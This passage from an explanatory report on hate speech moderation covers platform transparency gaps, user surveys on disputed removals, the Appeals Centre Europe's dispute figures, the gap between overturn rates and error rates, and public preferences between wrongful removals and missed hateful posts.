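The Act also created a public database in which platforms must explain each decision to restrict content. Researchers could in principle use it to study automated hate speech removals one by one, but Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram had marked none of their decisions as fully automated, although Meta's reports for the two platforms described extensive automation. X submitted almost no entries for the first 56 days of the study period and marked nearly all its decisions as manual, even though it made them on the day users posted the content.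 The entries do not include the posts themselves, so researchers cannot relabel a sample to find out which removals were wrong or whom the mistakes affected.

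## Appeals, complaints and surveys: what users report

A platform's records start with its own moderation decisions. Users can also describe what those records leave out, such as posts they decided not to write. But they rarely know whether software or a person removed a post, and those who complain or answer surveys may differ from other users.

### Removals that users disagreed with

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues asked 909 adults in the United States in autumn 2020 whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year "for reasons you disagreed with" (*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, 2021). 29% said they had lost content and 12% an account. The researchers recruited extra trans people, LGBTQ people, racial minorities and conservatives, so these totals don't describe the general public, and the comparisons between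 groups are more useful.

| Group | Lost content | Lost an account |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender | 46% | 19% |
| Cisgender | 26% | 10% |
| Conservative | 34% | 21% |
| Moderate | 25% | 10% |
| Black | No significant difference | 16% |
| White | No significant difference | 10% |

With other characteristics held constant, the odds of losing content were 3.2 times as high for trans participants as for non-trans participants, and the odds of losing an account were 4 times as high. Black participants' odds of losing an account were 2.5 times those of white participants.

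The survey question leaves out anyone who accepted a removal. A group could therefore report more removals either because platforms act against it more often or because its members disagree with the rules more often. To find out what the platforms had removed, Haimson and colleagues ran a second survey and analysed 207 descriptions that trans, Black and conservative people gave of removals, comparing them with the sites' published rules.

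Conservatives more often described losing posts that contained clear misinformation (14 of 70 people), nudity that the rules forbade (10) or hate speech (7). One man said Facebook had banned him for 30 days for writing that he hated LGBT people, which he called "just truth". Of the 66 trans participants, 14 had posts removed as "adult" content although the posts seemed to follow the rules, such as a link to an educational blog about surgery. Ten had lost posts that criticized dominant groups, such as men or white people. Of the 100 Black participants, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice. One said Facebook had removed a post about George Floyd's murder as hate speech.

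Haimson and colleagues conclude that the content removed from conservative participants mostly broke the rules, while the content removed from trans and Black participants was mostly taken down by mistake or fell into grey areas. One grey-area case was a trans participant's post about being sexually assaulted, which said "Men are trash". Facebook's rules at the time also banned contemptuous remarks about men, so this removal may have followed the rule as written. If so, even a more accurate classifier would have removed the post unless the rule had been different.

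The researchers saw only participants' own descriptions of their posts, which may have left out the worst parts. The researchers also disclose that they were all politically liberal and that none of them was Black. Their conclusion would be more reliable if coders with different politics had assessed the descriptions without knowing who wrote them. The survey is also only partly about hate speech, since at most 44 of the 207 people described the removal of hate speech, criticism of a dominant group, posts about racism or reclaimed slurs. Participants blamed volunteer moderators, not the platform, for about 23% of content removals.

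### When people describe experiences of racism

Studying the posts themselves avoids the problem of users describing them selectively. *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online* (Lee, Gligoric and colleagues, 2024) examined posts from a neighbourhood social media platform, including some in which people described racism they had experienced. Five widely used moderation algorithms, some of them large language models, disproportionately flagged these descriptions as toxic. Human users also flagged them disproportionately.

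Any complaint is likely to sound more negative than an ordinary post. *Won't you be my neighbor* (Lee, 2023), a dissertation on the same subject, compared accounts of discrimination with accounts of bad experiences unrelated to race, so general negativity is unlikely to explain the difference. A more plausible cause is that people who describe racist abuse often have to name a group and repeat what somebody said, as people do in counter-speech.

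Since people made the same kind of error as the software, human review may not correct it. Some platforms wait for user reports, as Meta now does for less severe violations. If neighbours report posts describing racism more readily than other complaints, reviewers on these platforms will see more of them, and any wrong decisions they make may become training labels.

In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely witnessed such suppression came to view the community, and their place in it, more negatively. Lee's dissertation also found that onlookers felt more alienated from the platform. In a false positive rate, each wrongly removed post counts as one error, no matter how many people notice its removal.

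Lee and colleagues also tested reframing the platform's guidelines, which reduced the silencing of these accounts by people across the political spectrum. Like the hints about dialect that made annotators more lenient towards African American English, this takes little effort and requires no new model. A platform that adopted it would still need to check that users continued to report real abuse. It would also need to test the wording separately in a policy prompt, because a language model may not respond as people do.

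### Disputes before an independent body

Under the Digital Services Act, users in the EU can take a platform's decision to a certified dispute body outside the courts. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Hate speech was the most common policy area. The centre's staff decide whether the platform followed its own rules, but the platform does not have to accept the result.

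| Hate speech disputes in which the centre reviewed the post | Decisions | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| The platform left the post up | 1,433 | 1,006 (70%) |
| The platform removed the post | 77 | 35 (45%) |

The centre overturned platforms' decisions both to remove posts and to leave them up, but nearly all of these cases concerned posts left up. In those cases, it overturned 83% of TikTok's decisions, 74% of Instagram's, 61% of Facebook's and 58% of YouTube's.

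These figures exclude default decisions, which the centre can make in the user's favour when a platform does not send the content. Across all policy areas, the centre made 7,378 default decisions and reviewed the content in 2,907 cases. Users won 59% of the reviewed cases. Including default decisions would raise their apparent success rate to 88%, even though the centre did not review the content in most of the cases.

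Organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted many of the disputes. Three of them accounted for more than 1,000 reviewed cases, and the centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of these. The rate was highest, at 84%, for the Slovak association digiQ. Most of its cases involved posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or the platforms had not assessed. Another organisation, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist Instagram comments around a Liverpool–Galatasaray football match in March 2026. Many of the comments compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's policy explicitly forbids. The centre had reviewed 20 of these disputes so far and overturned Meta's decision in all of them.

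Platforms often do not act when a user wins a dispute. The centre knows of only a handful of cases from the three campaigning organisations in which the platform carried out the centre's decision. In the others, the platform rejected the decision or did not respond.

Users have even less chance of a proper review when they lose an account. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. Most of the disputed suspensions concerned rules about accounts, followed by nudity and fraud, so they provide little evidence about hate speech enforcement. In one case that did involve hate speech rules, TikTok had suspended a Romanian user. In May 2025 the centre received the post and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok accepted the decision.

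### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake, so 10% of its removals are wrong. Every appeal goes to a reviewer who is always right. The overturn rate still depends on who appeals:

| Authors of wrongly removed posts who appeal | Authors of correctly removed posts who appeal | Appeals | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 | 10% |
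| 9% | 1% | 180 | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 820 | 1% |

The overturn rate equals the error rate only in the first row, where both groups are equally likely to appeal. People who know they broke a rule may not bother to appeal, which raises the overturn rate, while people who have lost trust in the platform may not appeal even when they are right, which lowers it.

Real figures vary just as much. In the first half of 2025, Facebook restored about 12 items it had removed for hateful conduct in the EU for every 100 complaints about such removals. The centre's rate was 45%, but this was based on only 77 cases from several platforms. Neither figure measures the share of all hate speech removals that were wrong.

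The selection is stronger for posts left up, because a campaign group that wants to demonstrate a failure has good reason to submit clear violations. A 70% overturn rate therefore does not mean that platforms wrongly reject 70% of hate speech reports. Selection may also explain some of the differences between platforms, if organisations sent clearer cases about TikTok than about YouTube. The totals of 1,433 under-blocking cases and 77 over-blocking cases do not show that under-blocking is 19 times as common.

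The same effect applies to geography. The hate speech complaints came mainly from France, followed by Belgium and Italy, according to Euronews (2026). Belgium has far fewer people than Germany or Spain, but one of the three campaigning organisations is based there. The ranking may therefore depend more on where people know about the centre than on where hate speech is worst.

Platforms also influence which cases get a review. The centre can follow the user's link to a post that is still online, but it needs the platform to provide a post that has been removed. Platforms failed to do this in about two-thirds of removal disputes across all policies, so the removals the centre did review may not be typical.

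The results are still strong evidence that moderation failed in particular cases. In the centre's judgement, at least 1,006 posts broke the platforms' own rules and stayed up after somebody objected to them. Platforms could let the centre estimate error rates by sending it random samples of removed posts and of reported posts they had left up.

### Self-censorship and leaving

The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun described "linguistic self-censorship" on TikTok in an interview with Yates of the University of Illinois. People invent spellings and expressions because they expect software to misjudge ordinary words, and Calhoun said the platform's practices particularly affect people who are already marginalised. Haimson and colleagues cite reports of Black activists who use slang and emojis to get past Facebook's moderation and keep back-up accounts in case they lose their main one. One participant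 in their survey, whose post about racism Facebook had removed, wrote that she had "found a safer platform".

Failing to block hate speech can also drive people away. According to the Council of Europe's *Hate speech levels across Europe alarming, stronger action needed*, the organisation's anti-racism commission concluded that hate speech causes people to withdraw from public life.

Both reactions can make a platform's figures look better. If users decide not to write a post, the platform can't wrongly remove it. If the targets of abuse leave, the platform may have fewer hateful replies to count, even though its users' attitudes haven't changed.

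Users' explanations of these harms are less reliable than their reports of what they did. Mayworm and colleagues describe the "folk theories" people form to explain unclear removals. For example, someone may believe that a platform hides every post containing the word "white" and start misspelling it. Their speech has changed even if the theory is false, but the misspelling is not evidence of how the classifier works.

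In *Drawing from justice theories to support targets of online harassment*, Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020) asked 573 people in the United States what would help the targets of abuse. Respondents favoured apologies, bans for offenders and content removal, but disliked mediation. A more accurate classifier could help with bans and removal, but not with apologies, which have to come from a person.

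### Which error the public minds more

*Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 13,475 people in ten countries. Participants read a post that called for the punishment of "filthy animals". A randomly assigned description said that the post attacked someone for their skin color or ethnicity, gender, or sexual orientation. Participants then chose whether the platform should do nothing, add a warning, show the post to fewer people, remove it or suspend the author.

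Most people wanted the platform to act, and the target's identity made little difference. Support for moderation was comparatively low in the United States and much higher in France, Brazil and South Africa. In most countries, people on the right were less likely than people on the left to favour removal or suspension. In all ten countries, people who ranked protection from harm above free speech were more likely to favour these measures.

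The question about values comes closer to asking respondents to choose between the two errors. Lower scores mean a stronger preference for free speech. The average was 56.3 in South Africa, 42.4 in the United States, 41.8 in Greece and 37.4 in Sweden, according to Tech Policy Press' *What People Want From Platforms Isn't What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*. Most of the other countries were near the middle, and respondents within each country disagreed widely.

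National law does not fully predict these attitudes. Germany has strict bans on hate speech, yet *Public attitudes on content moderation and freedom of expression*, a summary by the German research institute bidt, groups it with Sweden, Greece and the United States as countries that emphasise free expression. Overall, most respondents preferred a balance.

Answers also depend on how serious the speech is. Cherwell's *Oxford study reveals support for online content moderation over freedom of speech* (2025) reports that, in the same research project, 79% of all respondents and 63% of Americans wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence. Only 17% thought users should be allowed to post discriminatory attacks on groups. But the University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people considered hate and intolerance unavoidable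 on social media. People who see abuse as unavoidable may stop reporting it, which would make user reports a less reliable measure of how common it is.

These answers don't show how many wrongful removals people would accept to catch one more hateful post. Theocharis and colleagues deliberately used an extreme example and told participants why the attacker had chosen the target, so removing the post carried no risk of silencing a harmless speaker. Someone could want that post removed and still oppose a classifier that deletes ten friendly posts for every hateful one. Researchers could ask people whether they would accept such a classifier, vary the numbers, and use the answers to estimate the relative weight of wrongful removals and missed hateful posts, which determines the classifier's threshold.

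The ratio would probably differ between groups. In *Whose Judgments Count*, Chen and Lee (2026) reanalysed Kumar and colleagues' survey on toxic comments, using answers from 16,221 people in the United States. For the same comment, the estimated probability of wanting it removed was 39% for Asian respondents, 35% for Black respondents, 33% for Hispanic respondents and lower for white respondents. It was 33% for women and 30% for men.

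Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators and measured how much each team reduced the toxicity that each group of users perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group with all four realistic teams, between 10.6% and 13.5%, even though Black respondents wanted more removals than white respondents. Chen and Lee attribute this to other groups often leaving up the comments that Black users find most toxic. When five moderators voted on each comment, Black users remained less protected than white users until about 60% of the moderators were Black.

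The simulation credits a team with protecting a group whenever the team removes a comment that the group finds toxic, but it does not penalize removing harmless speech, so a team that deleted everything would get a perfect score.
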